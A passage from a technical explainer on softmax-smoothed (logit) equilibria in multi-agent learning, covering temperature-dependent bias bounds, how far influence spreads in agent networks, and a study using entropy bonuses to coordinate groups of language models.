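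At the softened equilibrium, a player's strategy loses at most τ log A/(1 − γ), the same bound as for a single decision-maker. The players also plan for slightly wrong transition probabilities, because these are the worst ones for the softened values. Wang bounds this second error by 2γ/(1 − γ) times the first bound. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.01, the two bounds are 0.23 and 4.1.

These figures assume that τ = 0.01 is allowed. If the crowd affects only immediate payoffs, by at most ℓ per unit of change, the action values can change by up to ℓ/(1 − γ). The theorem's temperature threshold is then proportional to the effective horizon. The bias bound multiplies the temperature by the horizon again, so at the lowest temperature with a guarantee, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon.

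### How far influence spreads in a network

Temperature also determines how much of a network an agent has to consider. In *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026) study cooperating agents that share an average payoff. Planning for all of them at once is infeasible, so each agent considers only the agents within a few links of it. This is safe only if an agent's influence fades with distance.

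One agent's state can affect another's next state directly or through the actions that agents choose in response. The strength of the indirect effect is the effect of actions on next states times the strategy's reactivity to states. For softmax strategies, this reactivity is at most L/(2τ), where L is now the most that one agent's state can change an action's score. Earlier tests used the worst-case actions regardless of the strategy, so they can indicate strong coupling even when a smooth strategy makes the indirect effect very small.

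In their simplest example, one agent's next state copies another's last action. If we extend this to a ring in which every agent copies the one before it and sees only its own state, and set L = 1, the influence shrinks by a factor of at least 2τ per link.

| τ | Influence left after one link, at most | Links until it is below about 1% | Bias bound per agent, two actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2 | 3.5 |
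| 1 | 50% | 7 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 83% | 26 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 100% | No guarantee | 0.35 |

Agents need a wider neighbourhood to get a smaller bias, and the guarantee does not hold at τ = 0.5 or below. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest staying at a temperature just high enough for the guarantee, or lowering it in stages while widening the neighbourhood. No temperature helps if the direct route is too strong by itself, because smoothing the strategies weakens only the route through actions.

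With discounting there is no such threshold, because γ already makes distant influence fade, though slowly. In the paper's example with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 requires a neighbourhood of about 458 links with discounting alone, and about 7 when discounting is combined with a network factor of one half.

### The softened equilibrium as the target

The softened equilibrium may be a better target than a Nash equilibrium, even when the aim is not to predict how people play, in which case its distance from a Nash equilibrium is not a drawback, as the discussion of these thresholds has assumed. A game with several Nash equilibria doesn't determine which one the players should reach, and players who aim at different ones can do badly. Above the threshold there is only one logit equilibrium, and play converges to it from any starting point, including after a disturbance.

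Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, make this case for groups of language models that work on a task together. One model may try to divide the work while another expects a debate, and either approach would work if both followed it. They add an entropy bonus with a separate temperature for each agent and state, and prove that the equilibrium is unique and that learning converges quickly if the bonus outweighs the coupling between agents. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, their method that only steers the models' prompts beat other prompt-based methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and their separate fine-tuning method beat other fine-tuning methods by 8.5 points. Because the uniqueness condition can be too strict for large models, Xie and colleagues use it mainly as a design principle. The gains are therefore evidence that the bonus helps, but not that these systems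 have a unique equilibrium.

A unique equilibrium can still give players low payoffs. In the matching game, the only logit equilibrium above τ = 1 is the even split, where each player earns 0 on average, while either convention would earn each of them 1. The Nash gap doesn't measure this loss, because the even split is also a Nash equilibrium.

Softmax smoothing can favour the better convention when conventions have different payoffs. If matching on heads pays both players 1, matching on tails pays 0.5 and a mismatch pays 0, the only logit equilibrium at τ = 0.6 has both showing heads 73% of the time. But if each player chooses between a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a joint project that pays 1 if both join and −1 to anyone who joins alone, the only logit equilibrium at the same temperature has each player joining about 10% of the time. Each then earns about 0.37 on average, whereas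 both would earn 1 if they always joined. The softmax favours the action that does better against an unpredictable partner, which is not always the one that pays best when the players coordinate.
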